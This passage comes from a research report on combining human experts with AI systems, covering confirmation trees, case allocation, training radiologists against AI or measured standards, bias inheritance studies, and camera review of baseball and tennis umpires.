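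The tree improves on advice because people rarely change their minds. When the machine was right and a person had first disagreed with it, people who received its advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent second person chose that answer 71% of the time. The tree did worse than advice when the machine was wrong, because advised people rejected the machine's answer 80% of the time and the second person only 47%. The tree still came out ahead overall because the machine was right on 77% of the cases. It would be a poor choice where people are there mainly to catch the machine's mistakes.

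The tree doesn't always beat the machine alone. Its final answer differs from the machine's only when both people disagree with the machine. Let $p_H$ be the accuracy of each person and $p_M$ the machine's. If all their errors are independent, the tree gains when both people are right and the machine is wrong, which has probability $p_H^2(1-p_M)$. It loses when both people are wrong and the machine is right, which has probability $(1-p_H)^2 p_M$. The gains are larger when

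$$\left(\frac{p_H}{1-p_H}\right)^2 > \frac{p_M}{1-p_M}$$

Radiologists who are right 80% of the time have odds of 4 to 1 of being right. Squaring those odds gives 16 to 1, or an accuracy of about 94%, so the tree beats any machine less accurate than that. For fact-checkers who are right 69% of the time, the limit is about 83%, and Sol's accuracy is already higher. Two people with the same training often make the same mistakes, which lowers the limit further.

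The tree also takes more human work than delegation, because one person judges every case and a second judged between 22% and 49% of them, depending on the dataset. The tree saves work only where two people already judge every case, as in some breast-screening programmes. A hospital could reserve its best radiologists for the disagreements. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, pairing the least accurate third of people with a tie-breaker from the top third was 17 points more accurate than giving the same people AI advice. Tie-breakers from the bottom third gave slightly worse results than AI advice.

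Berger and colleagues simulated all of this by pairing answers people had given without AI. In a real hospital, a tie-breaker would know the case had already caused a disagreement, and might take more care or guess which answer came from the machine.

### Fewer options or fewer facts

The machine can also limit the expert's options. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) built a game in which players try to stop a forest fire by putting out one burning square at a time. An AI scores every burning square, and the player can choose only among those with scores close to the best. A single setting controls how close, ranging from allowing any burning square to allowing only the highest-scoring one.

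In the study, 1,600 people played 16,000 games. With the best setting, players did about 30% better than players without help and 2.3% better than the AI alone. They didn't have to judge when to trust the AI, which people find hard in most experiments on advice. The players still made every move, so the system didn't reduce the number of decisions people had to make. Straitouri and colleagues call the game a toy task and recommend tests on real tasks.

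In radiology, the system might list three possible diagnoses and make the radiologist choose one. If the right diagnosis were missing, she could not give it, even if she knew it from the patient's history. The department would have to weigh that loss against the benefit of preventing her worst mistakes.

Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study a system that picks a few facts from a long file and shows them to the person who decides, without making a prediction. The facts are true even if the system chooses them badly, and the person can combine them with anything else she knows. In a simulation with about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the error by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also led to less error than showing all 43 facts, because some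 true facts mislead a reader about a particular home.

A system's choice of which facts to show also conveys information. If it highlights only what is unusual, a reader who knows this can assume that the rest of the file is normal, while a reader who doesn't has to guess. Guo and Spiess prove that a system designed for readers who know how it chooses facts can perform arbitrarily badly for readers who don't, and they recommend designing for readers who don't know. Their simulation had no human participants, and in their basic model the algorithm knows everything that determines the right decision, whereas a hospital's system would know much less.

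### The case for separate roles

Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard who also worked on the radiology experiment, and the physician Eric Topol would go further and give radiologists and AI separate roles. Their argument appeared in the journal *Radiology* and is the subject of a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). They say that radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, so they ignore good suggestions and follow bad ones. Unclear workflows and worries about liability have also slowed the use of AI. They propose three models:

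- **AI first.** The AI does the early work, such as gathering background from the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the image.
- **Doctor first.** The radiologist reads the image, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation.** The AI handles some cases, the radiologist handles others, and they share the rest.

Only case allocation is delegation as this report uses the term. The other two models divide the steps of a single case, and the radiologist still interprets every image. They may save time, but experiments on who should decide which cases provide little evidence for or against them. In the AI-first model, the summary of a patient's records also leaves things out and the radiologist may not know why, which is the problem Guo and Spiess describe.

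The fact-checking experiment supports case allocation. Accuracy was 74.7% when GPT-4o decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest without seeing its probabilities, against 72.3% when people decided every case with its advice. People also spent about a third as much time under case allocation. However, the participants were amateurs judging Wikipedia statements, and Rajpurkar and Topol themselves call for pilot programmes in real clinics before hospitals rely on any of the models.

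One objection to dividing the cases is that the law can hold a human expert responsible but not an algorithm, as Berger and colleagues point out. If the system clears an image and the patient turns out to have cancer, no radiologist made the mistake. The hospital that set the cut-off could still compensate the patient, but nobody could explain how they had weighed that patient's case. This matters most where people are entitled to reasons, as in court. It is a weaker argument for having a radiologist sign off on decisions that she mostly makes worse. In the fact-checking experiment, giving people the final say on everything lowered accuracy by 2.6 points compared with the best division, and with Sol the estimated loss is 3.7 points. The confirmation tree is a possible compromise because at least one person has independently reached every final answer.

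The law may also limit the department's choice. As Berger and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. The Act requires that people be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, override its output and stop it, but it does not in general require a person to decide every case. A department might comply by having radiologists check a sample of the automated images, though it is unclear how large a sample would satisfy a regulator. Where a law does require a person to decide each case, the department cannot leave any cases to the system alone. It should then show its radiologists the system's probability if tests confirm that this helps them, as it helped the fact-checkers.

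Rare cases unlike any in the machine's training data are the hardest to allocate. Calibration is averaged over the test cases, so a system can be right on 98% of the images it labels healthy and still be wrong on nearly every patient with a new kind of implant, if the test included few or no such patients. The system may also give these images high confidence scores, and the rule would then automate them. Agarwal and colleagues suggest recalibrating the machine as the cases change, but that works only for slow changes that show up in the data.

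Radiologists who review every image with the system's answer on the screen are an unreliable safeguard, because people spend less time on a case when the machine is confident. Random checks by radiologists who can't see the system's answer work better, but they find rare errors slowly. If a new kind of error affects one automated image in 500, the department must check about 1,500 images to have a 95% chance of finding even one. If the system handles 300 images a day and radiologists check one in ten, that takes 50 days. The department can protect some patients sooner by listing the kinds of image that its test of the system did not cover and sending those to a radiologist, whatever probability the system gives.

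## Decide what people should be trained to match

Most of the arrangements above leave some images to radiologists, and the department can use the system's answers to train them. A trainee could read 500 old images in a week and see the system's answer after each one.

The department could have three aims for this training. It could want her to give the same answers as the system, measured by how often they agree. It could want her to learn the reasons behind the answers, such as which features of a shadow matter and how much, measured by her accuracy on new images with the system off. Or it could want her to learn when the system is wrong, measured by how often she is right when she overrules it. The system's output is enough to teach its answers, but the department also needs a reference standard to check that she has learned good reasons or to find the system's errors. The aims can conflict,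 because a trainee who always matches the system also repeats its errors.

People may be able to learn to judge well alone without a stream of AI answers. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) uses AI to guide people towards fairer judgements that they can make without it. The paper compares permanent AI assistance to never taking the training wheels off a bicycle. It borrows a theory that people correct a bias if they know they have it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and adjust their answers. Ben, the radiologist whose nodule measurements ran 2 mm too high, mainly needed to know the size and direction of his error.

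### Measured and predicted answers

A machine can serve as the reference standard only if it measures the right answer rather than predicting it. The cameras in a baseball stadium measure where the pitch crossed the plate, and the rules define a strike mostly by that location. The cameras make errors, but an engineer can find them with a ball in a known position. The department's system predicts the chance of a nodule from earlier images and never observes the tissue in the patient's lung. The same software can also measure a nodule's width if technicians have checked it on plastic test objects of known size, but it still only predicts whether the nodule is cancer.

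In the department's test on 1,000 images, the radiologist disagreed with the system on 280 and was right on 100 of those. If she trained to match the system, more than a third of the corrections would teach her something false, and her mistakes on the 20 images that both got wrong would go uncorrected. Training against the biopsy results would correct all 200 of her mistakes and none of her correct answers.

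### A better expert and a worse pair

Matching a prediction can still make the radiologist more accurate, because the software is right more often than she is. Whether it helps the hospital depends on how accurate she and the software are together, which we can calculate with the formula for averaging two measurements. Suppose again that the spread of errors, as a percentage of a nodule's true volume, is 8 for the software and 10 for the radiologist, but that their errors now have a correlation of 0.3. Training then reduces her spread to 8.5 in one of two ways. She may learn to copy the software, including, for example, its habit of overestimating nodules next to blood vessels, which raises the correlation to 0.9. Or she may practise on nodules of known volume, which reduces her errors and leaves the correlation at 0.3.

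| | Her spread | Correlation | Best weight on her reading | Spread of the pair | Her average error where the software is 16% too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 0.3 | 34% | 7.09 | 6% too high |
| After copying the software | 8.5 | 0.9 | 20% | 7.96 | 15% too high |
| After practising on known volumes | 8.5 | 0.3 | 46% | 6.64 | 5% too high |

Copying makes her a better reader but leaves the pair barely ahead of the software alone, at 8. The last column shows why, assuming a straight-line relation between the two sets of errors. Before training, a large mistake by the software usually stood out because her reading was about 10 points away from it. After copying, the two readings are almost the same, so nobody has a reason to look again. Training that brings her spread to 8.5 helps the pair only if the correlation between her errors and the software's ends up below about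 0.48.

Matching therefore helps when she will work without the software, since her own spread falls from 10 to 8.5 either way. It also helps when consistency is the goal. A hospital that tracks a nodule's growth over several visits needs every radiologist to measure it the same way, and if they all read 5% too high, the growth rate is still right. But matching reduces accuracy when her job is to catch the software's errors.

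In the department's test, radiologists who saw the system's output scored below the system alone, so training them to match it would not have lost any benefit from combining the two. It would have raised their assisted score by stopping them from wrongly overriding the system. But a hospital that wants radiologists to always agree with the system could save their time by automating the task.

Copying does similar damage when several people pool their readings. If three radiologists' errors each have a spread of 10 and correlations of 0.3, the error in their average reading has a spread of 7.3. If all three copy the software, each radiologist's spread falls to 8.5, but the correlations rise to 0.8, so the spread for the average rises to 7.9. In *Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) ran simulations based on their experimental data and found that groups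 of people who worked with an AI were far less effective than groups without one. They suggest personalising the AI's advice, which did well in their simulations for both individuals and groups.

### People who keep a machine's mistakes

The correlation of 0.9 is invented, but experiments have found that people do adopt a machine's errors, even when nobody sets out to train them. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) gave participants a made-up diagnostic task. Each "tissue sample" was a square of 2,500 dark and light cells. For half the participants, more dark cells than light ones meant disease, and for the other half the reverse was true. A fictitious AI labelled the samples while participants judged them. It mislabelled every sample with 40% dark cells and labelled all the others correctly. Participants then judged more samples without the AI.

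In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the task but moved the AI's mistakes to samples with 60% dark cells. Some participants first read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives the share of errors on the one kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
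| 2023, 199 people | With AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, 197 people | With AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| | Alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |
| 2026, 243 people | With AI and no warning, then alone | 35% | 24% |
| | With AI after a warning, then alone | 32% | 15% |
| | Alone throughout | 4% | 6% |

The participants in the 2023 experiments made almost no errors on the other samples, so it was the AI that misled them. After the AI was removed, those who had used it also tended to give its wrong label to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which it had never labelled. Doing the task alone first did not protect them, and neither did noticing the AI's mistakes, since 81% of the 197 people in the second experiment said they had detected some.

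The evidence for warnings is mixed. In an earlier 2026 experiment with 198 people, those who had read the warning made about half as many of these errors once they no longer had the AI (14% against 28%). In the larger experiment, the difference between the warned and unwarned groups (15% against 24%) was not statistically significant. Vicente and Matute stress that the unwarned group differed reliably from people who had never used the AI and the warned group did not. This is weaker evidence than a direct difference between the warned and unwarned groups would be. The warning also had no clear effect on how people labelled the ambiguous samples.

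The participants were students and online volunteers, the task was easy without help, and the phase without the AI came directly after the phase with it. The 2023 paper calls the influence long-term, but its experiments measured it only within one session. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have been slow to start thinking for themselves again, or may have learned a new rule. The slowness would soon wear off, but a radiologist could keep following a wrong rule for years. Testing the same people a week later would help to distinguish the two explanations.

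People also learn from an accurate machine. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were drifting to the right. They gave their own estimate before seeing an algorithm's, so they could not copy its answer. One algorithm always gave the true percentage, which makes it a measuring machine in the sense used here. Working with it cut people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Another algorithm's estimates were about 25 points too high, and people's estimates rose by about 2 points. A third algorithm was as inaccurate as the biased one, but its errors were random, and it neither reduced people's error nor biased their estimates. People seem to learn any consistent pattern in a machine's answers, whether or not it is correct. They also thought the accurate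 algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

Machines that learn from experts' labels can make this worse. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people looked at 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sad, but people judged 53% to be sad. A neural network trained on their answers classified 65% as sad. New participants then worked with the network, and the share of sets they called sad in their own first judgements rose from about 50% to 61% by the last block. Other participants, who saw people's answers instead of the network's, did not shift. When trained on the true answers, the same network was right 96% of the time and had almost no bias.

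A hospital could accidentally create this loop by training a system on its radiologists' readings and then training new radiologists on the system's output. The system would exaggerate a small mistake that most of the older radiologists shared, and the new ones would learn the larger mistake. However, the researchers found that the network exaggerated a bias most when its training labels were noisy, and half-second judgments of faces are much noisier than X-ray readings. The loop should therefore be weaker where experts mostly agree and are right.

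### Finding out when the machine was wrong

People need to be shown when a machine was wrong to learn its weak spots. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered hard reasoning questions with two options each, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. The first four conversations gave the model a track record, and the fifth measured how much people relied on it. Participants who saw the correct answer after every conversation followed the model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Those who didn't see the correct answers followed the always-right model 38% of the time and the always-wrong model 48% of the time, and the researchers found the two equally persuasive.

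The participants only had to learn whether the model was good or bad overall. A radiologist has to learn which images a generally good system gets wrong, which takes many more cases. If people without feedback cannot spot an adviser that is wrong every time, they are unlikely to find a weakness that appears in one image in ten. *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, which also gave no feedback, found no overall sign that people used the AI better as they went along.

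*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled and recorded what opportunities each gave its participants to learn. The typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether decisions were right. Only 10 studies gave that feedback. The August 2026 version compares results with and without it, using Hedges' *g* to measure the gap between the human–AI pair and the better of the two alone.

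| Results from studies with | Number of results | Average effect (*g*) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The evidence for feedback on its own is tentative, with an 84% probability that it is associated with better results. The difference was larger in studies where the AI explained its answers (0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

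Explanations and results could plausibly teach more together than either does alone. Suppose the system marks the place where a rib crosses a blood vessel as the reason for its alarm, and the biopsy finds nothing. A radiologist who sees both the mark and the biopsy result learns to distrust alarms at that spot. She needs the result to know that the system was wrong, and the explanation to know what kind of mistake it made.

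The figures are too weak to establish this, because no study in the set gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The direction of the results stayed the same when the researchers adjusted, one at a time, for each of the other factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered. But the 24 results with both explanations and feedback come from only four studies, and in one of them, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts*, the gains did not depend on explanations.

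Almost all the feedback in these studies came after each case, but a radiologist waiting for biopsy results cannot get feedback that way. The department could instead train radiologists on old images with known outcomes. The trainee would read each image, see the system's answer and explanation, and then learn what the patient had. The set should include more of the system's mistakes than she would see in practice, so that she sees enough of each kind. The department should tell her this, or she may conclude that the system is worse than it is.

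### Learning how sure to be

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports that earlier attempts to improve people's calibration by telling them the right answer after each case have failed. The study tried training people with a machine's probabilities instead. In the experiment, 300 novices judged how likely it was that white blood cells in pictures were cancerous. They did 100 pictures with the right answers, then practised with an AI's output shown after each judgement, and finally worked alone.

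The AI was right 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model because it had learned from people's probability judgements. A second group saw probabilities recalibrated to fit the model's accuracy, most of them close to 0% or 100%. A third saw only its verdicts. Novices in all three groups started out far too confident, giving answers of at most 10% or at least 90% nearly half the time. Calibration error, where 0 is perfect, fell from 0.063 to 0.041 among novices who saw the cautious probabilities and barely changed in the other groups.

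The cautious display understated how certain the model should be, but it gave learners a useful example to copy. A model that is right 94% of the time should be nearly certain about most pictures. A novice who is right 70% of the time should not, and copying the model's certainty would reinforce her overconfidence. The cautious display did not give novices an advantage in recognising cancer, since all three groups became about 3 points more accurate, with no reliable difference between them. The novices may have learned to lower their confidence in every answer without learning which cells are hard to judge. That is still useful for a doctor whose colleagues act on her stated confidence, but a department should not expect a display chosen for calibration to improve diagnosis as well.

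### Helping now or teaching for later

A doctor who gets a machine's advice every day also learns from it, and the advice that helps her most today may not teach her the most. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this for a doctor who estimates a patient's risk from tests that an algorithm selects. The doctor adds up the test results, weighting each one. The algorithm has access to both the correct weights and the weights the doctor uses.

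In their example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The doctor uses 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15, so she badly overrates the most informative test. Each test she sees adds the square of her mistake about its weight to her expected error, and each test she doesn't see adds the square of its true weight.

| Test | True weight | Her weight | Error if she sees it | Error if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
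| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

For a single patient, the algorithm minimizes error by hiding the most informative test and showing the doctor the other two. This gives an error of 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 if it shows all three. But suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. If she sees all three tests, her error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for every later one. If she sees only two, her error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one, because she never learns to read the hidden test. By the third patient, showing all three tests gives a lower total error.

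Noti and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the algorithm can always do as well by showing the doctor one well-chosen set of tests every time as by varying the tests. The best set is more informative when the doctor learns faster or the hospital cares more about future patients. If the hospital cares enough about them, the most informative set is always best, however badly the doctor reads it at first.

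*Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) studies a similar teacher when test results are correlated. A doctor can then partly infer a result she has not seen, but she learns a test's weight only by seeing its result. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), the person makes every decision with the AI's help and has to learn through repetition how best to use it.

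Noti and colleagues' model assumes that a doctor who uses a test often enough learns its true weight. This is the model's weak point for a hospital, because she would have to find out what her patients had, and many doctors do not. If she doesn't, showing her the test she misreads could repeat the largest error in the table indefinitely. The model also gives a reason why a hospital might buy the wrong system. If it compares products by how well doctors do with them in the first month, it will favour the one that shows doctors only what they already understand.

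## Baseball umpires trained against a measured strike zone

Baseball umpires train against cameras that measure each pitch's location rather than predict the right call, so matching the machine should nearly always make them more accurate. Major League Baseball (MLB), the top professional league in North America, has scored its umpires with cameras since the 2000s and has published the location of every pitch since 2008.

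A pitcher throws the ball past a batter to a catcher, who crouches behind a slab called home plate. If the batter doesn't swing, the umpire standing behind the catcher decides whether the ball passed through the *strike zone*, an imaginary box as wide as the plate, 17 inches, reaching from the hollow below the batter's kneecap to about the middle of his torso. A pitch through the box is a strike, and one outside it is a ball. A swing that misses is also a strike. After three strikes the batter is out, and after four balls he walks to first base, so every call helps one of the teams. A fastball arrives in about 450 milliseconds and is over the plate for about 10. The umpire makes roughly 150 of these calls a game. He has no private information, because only whether the ball passed through the box should affect the call.

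The league's first tracking system, QuesTec, went into a few stadiums in 2001 and later into 13. Umpires were supposed to receive a disc showing every pitch and their call on it. *Umpire Analytics* (Mills, 2017) reports that some discs never arrived and that one veteran said he threw his in the trash. By 2008 every stadium had a newer camera system, PITCHf/x, which locates a pitch to within about half an inch. From 2009 umpires could read a detailed report online after each game. The same year, a new agreement with their union tied performance incentives to the measurements.

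Mills (2017), in *Technological innovations in monitoring and evaluation*, found that umpires improved across the league, with timing that fits the arrival of the monitoring technology and, later, of more training and feedback. The gains that came with added training and immediate feedback were larger among younger umpires.

### Three million calls

Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone (2024), in *The psychophysics of home plate umpire calls*, worked out which parts of the umpires' judgement had changed. Their data are 3,001,019 calls that 121 umpires made between 2008 and 2015. For each umpire, they estimated the probability that he calls a strike on a pitch at distance $d$ from the centre of his own zone:

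$$\Pr(\text{strike}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(d-\alpha)}} \qquad\qquad d = \left(|x-x_0|^r + \left|\frac{y-y_0}{\lambda}\right|^r\right)^{1/r}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the pitch's horizontal and vertical position in feet, and $x_0$ and $y_0$ are the centre of the umpire's zone. The boundary $\alpha$ is the distance from the centre at which he is equally likely to call a ball or a strike, so the zone is $2\alpha$ wide. The number $\lambda$ sets the zone's height relative to its width, and $r$ sets its shape, from an ellipse at $r=2$ to a sharp-cornered rectangle when $r$ is very large. The last parameter, $\beta$, measures his consistency separately from his bias. An umpire with a high $\beta$ switches abruptly from strikes to balls at the edge of his zone, even if the edge is in the wrong place.

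Umpires' consistency rose by about a third. An umpire with a $\beta$ of 8.5 calls a strike on about 20% of pitches that pass two inches outside his own boundary, and raising $\beta$ by a third reduces that to about 13%.

The boundary also moved towards the rulebook. The average zone narrowed from about 2.0 feet in 2008 to 1.9 feet in 2015, against a rulebook width of 1.42 feet. That is 1.2 inches, although the paper's discussion gives the change as about 2.5. The comparison with 1.42 feet makes umpires look worse than they are, because the cameras report the centre of the ball and a pitch is a strike if any part of the ball crosses the plate. A perfect umpire's zone would therefore measure about 1.66 feet. The bottom of the zone moved more noticeably. According to Mills, umpires called a pitch at the hollow of the knee a strike about 25% of the time in 2008 and more than 60% of the time by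 2015.

Umpires also give the home team's pitchers a slightly larger zone. The difference was about 0.2 inches in both 2008 and 2015, even though almost everything else improved over that period. In the model, a difference of that size changes the chance of a strike call by about two percentage points for a pitch right on the side edge. Of the biases that depend on how many balls and strikes the batter already has, a few faded and most stayed the same.

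Flannagan and colleagues conclude that home-team bias arises when the umpire decides rather than when he sees the pitch, so sharper perception does not change it. They think the league would have to reward umpires specifically for reducing it. Another likely reason the bias persists is that an umpire could not find it in his own reports, because it is smaller than the cameras' half-inch margin and one game contains too few close calls to reveal it. A hospital would have the same difficulty if its radiologists were slightly more willing to report nodules in private patients. Each radiologist's accuracy score would look fine, and the bias would show only when private patients were compared with others across the whole department.

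The age comparison covers the 86 umpires who had reached the major leagues by 2008, when they were 30 to 62 years old. Older and younger umpires started out about equally consistent, but the younger ones improved faster. On the estimated trend, a 30-year-old who starts at 8.5 gains 4 units in ten years and a 60-year-old gains 2.1. The older umpires may learn more slowly, or may have had more habits to undo. Mills adds that newer umpires often compete for permanent contracts, which gives them more reason to try.

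### How accurate umpires have become

Estimates of umpires' accuracy depend on what counts as an error. Mills uses the same fixed box for every batter and counts a call as wrong if it disagrees with where the ball crossed the front of the plate. MLB's own grades are more lenient because they allow a margin around the edge of the zone. Baseball Analytics' *Umpires calling balls and strikes better than ever before* gives a second series of accuracy estimates. FanGraphs' *We May Never Find Out How Good Umpires Can Be* gives the longest series and also separates out the pitches near the edge.

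| Series | Correct calls in 2008 | Correct calls in the last season covered |
|---|---|---|
| Mills | 85.4% | 89.9% (2015) |
| Baseball Analytics | 84.4% | 88% (2013) |
| FanGraphs, all called pitches | 81.3% | 92.4% (2022) |
| FanGraphs, pitches near the edge | 66.2% | 80.9% (2022) |

The three series differ by four points for the same season, presumably because they use different strike zones, so they can't be combined to measure change over time. All three rise, and *On the Association of Umpire Performance with Age and Experience in MLB* cites evidence that the improvement continued through 2023. By 2022 umpires hardly ever missed an easy pitch, and 96% of their mistakes were near the edge of the zone.

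The Conversation's *An analysis of nearly 4 million pitches* reported that umpires got at least one call in five wrong, but it also counted 14 mistakes a game in 2018. Fourteen mistakes in about 150 calls is 9%, so the higher figure probably refers to a narrower set of pitches.

### Whether the training did it

Some of the gain came from replacing umpires. FanGraphs compared ten veterans who retired before the 2023 season with the ten who took their places. After adjusting for the difficulty of the pitches and the standard of the period, the new umpires were about one point more accurate. With 87 regular umpires, as in 2015, replacing ten would raise the league's accuracy by only about 0.1 points, while the actual gain from 2008 to 2022 averaged 0.8 points a year. Individual umpires also got better. They improved on their previous season in 398 of 597 cases, and the 86 whom Flannagan and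 colleagues followed had all started work before the feedback began. But the gain from turnover may also be partly an effect of the scoring, because FanGraphs believes that younger umpires could not have reached the major leagues without good scores. A hospital could likewise use a reference standard when it hires.

Changes in equipment may also explain some of the measured improvement. A noisy tracker marks some correct calls as wrong, so a better one makes umpires look more accurate even if they haven't changed. MLB moved to a radar-based system in 2016, which shifted the measurements slightly, and Flannagan and colleagues ended their analysis at 2015 for that reason. The FanGraphs series spans the change, so some of its 11-point gain may come from the equipment. The gain of about 4.5 points in Mills's series is less likely to.

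The effect of feedback is harder to separate from the other changes that came with it. Umpires got their online reports and new incentives in the same year, and they also knew that anyone with a computer could check their calls. Instructions alone can have an effect. In 2001 MLB told umpires to call more strikes, and the strike rate jumped, although QuesTec was also being introduced in a few stadiums that year. On the other hand, Mills notes that accurate umpires were hardly more likely than others to get the prestigious postseason games, so the incentives may have been weak.

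No comparison group exists to settle this, because every major-league umpire worked with the cameras after 2008. QuesTec came closer to providing one, since it covered only some stadiums. SABR's *Is There Racial Bias Among Umpires?* describes a study that used this difference to test whether umpires favoured pitchers of their own race less when the league was grading them. The study's researchers argued that monitoring removed the bias, but other analyses have found no robust racial bias.

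The best evidence that the measured standard mattered is that the bottom edge of the called zone moved down to where the rulebook puts it, and umpires who had ignored low strikes for years began to call them. Practice or better eyesight would have made umpires more consistent about the zone they already called. The standard could have reached them through the reports, the incentives or plain instructions. Correcting the calls also had a drawback, because batters and pitchers had adapted to the umpires' mistakes. Scoring fell by almost 1.2 runs a game between 2008 and 2014, and Mills reports estimates that the umpires' calls account for 0.3 to 0.5 of that.

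### Players who appeal to the machine

In 2022, umpires still miscalled about 11 pitches per game near the edge of the strike zone. For the 2026 season, MLB kept the umpires and introduced the Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge System, which lets players appeal calls to a camera system. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, the batter, pitcher or catcher must make the challenge himself, immediately after the call, by tapping his cap or helmet, and the machine's ruling is final. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if it fails.

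ABS cameras measure each pitch against a strike zone defined by the league. The zone runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, and the system checks the ball over the middle of the plate. For a six-foot batter, the zone is 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground, however he stands. The rulebook zone depends on his knees and torso in his batting stance, so a call that was right under the old definition can be wrong under the new one.

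Players made 10,557 challenges in the regular season, or 4.35 a game, and won 5,686 of them (54%). KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* gives success rates of 59% for catchers, 49% for batters and 40% for pitchers. In the first two rounds of the playoffs, players won 71 of 121 challenges (59%), according to the Associated Press's *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason*.

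The 54% is much higher than umpires' overall error rate because players challenged only about 3% of calls and picked ones they thought were wrong. If umpires were as accurate in 2026 as in 2022, they made about 11 mistakes in every 150 calls. Challenges corrected between two and three of those, so roughly four mistakes in five would have stood.

The overturn rate also changes when the umpires' accuracy does not. Players won 61% of their challenges in the first three innings, when losing one might matter later. In the ninth inning, usually the last, when they had little reason to save challenges, they made more and won 40%. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, which covers the season to mid-June, shows the same pattern within a single turn at bat. Players won 59% of their challenges on the first pitch and 38% when the next call would decide the outcome.

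Rankings of umpires by overturn rate are misleading for the same reason. Among umpires who faced more than 100 challenges, one had 66% of his challenged calls overturned and another had 42%. An umpire who gets 12 of 150 calls wrong would have an overturn rate of 50% if players challenged six of his calls and were right about three. An umpire who gets only six of 150 wrong would have a higher rate, 67%, if players challenged three of his calls and were right about two. Courts face the same selective labels problem, but baseball can avoid it because the cameras also track the pitches that nobody challenges.

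Judging the players who challenge calls is no easier. The Los Angeles Dodgers' manager barred batter Andy Pages from challenging after he won 11 of 25 challenges in the regular season and then lost one in the playoffs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026). His regular-season success rate was 44%, compared with an average of 49% for batters, and bad luck could easily explain the gap.

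There is little evidence yet on whether umpires call pitches differently when players can appeal. FanSided's *Dylan Cease and Jacob Misiorowski are exposing the biggest ABS myth* (2026) reports that the zone shrank by roughly 11% and that walks rose early in the season to a level not seen since 1950. Strikeouts were nearly as common as in 2025. The article is a fan site's summary and does not separate the effect of the new zone definition from any change in how umpires call pitches.

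An experiment in the minor leagues is more informative because it had a comparison group. It tested camera appeals on checked swings, which the batter tries to stop halfway and the umpire must rule on. KSL's *Could checked-swing reviews curb strikeouts?* (2026) describes two leagues that both used a new definition, counting a swing once the bat had turned more than 45 degrees. In one, batters could appeal to the cameras from May, and the share of swings that missed fell from 25.3% to 24.1%. In the other, players had no appeals, and the share barely changed, from 23.0% to 22.9%. Successful appeals were far too rare to explain the drop, at about one every seven games. Umpires who knew batters could appeal probably ruled fewer checked swings to be swings, although batters may also have changed their behaviour.

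### Line calls in tennis

Tennis has had appeals for longer than baseball, and researchers know more about how its umpires responded. In 2006 the men's professional tour began to let players challenge a call that a ball was in or out. Hawk-Eye, a system that reconstructs the ball's path from six to ten cameras with an average error of 3.6 mm, decided each challenge, and the result appeared on a large screen. Because television companies were already using Hawk-Eye, *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) could measure umpires' mistakes in 109 matches from before the change and 589 from after.

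Before the change, umpires were wrong on 13.9% of balls that bounced within 100 mm of a line. Afterwards the error rate was about 1.1 percentage points (8%) lower, but the drop is not statistically significant after controlling for factors such as the ball's speed and distance from the line. The kind of mistake changed much more. The error rate rose by 8.5 percentage points, or a third, on balls that landed out by less than 20 mm, and fell on balls that landed just in.

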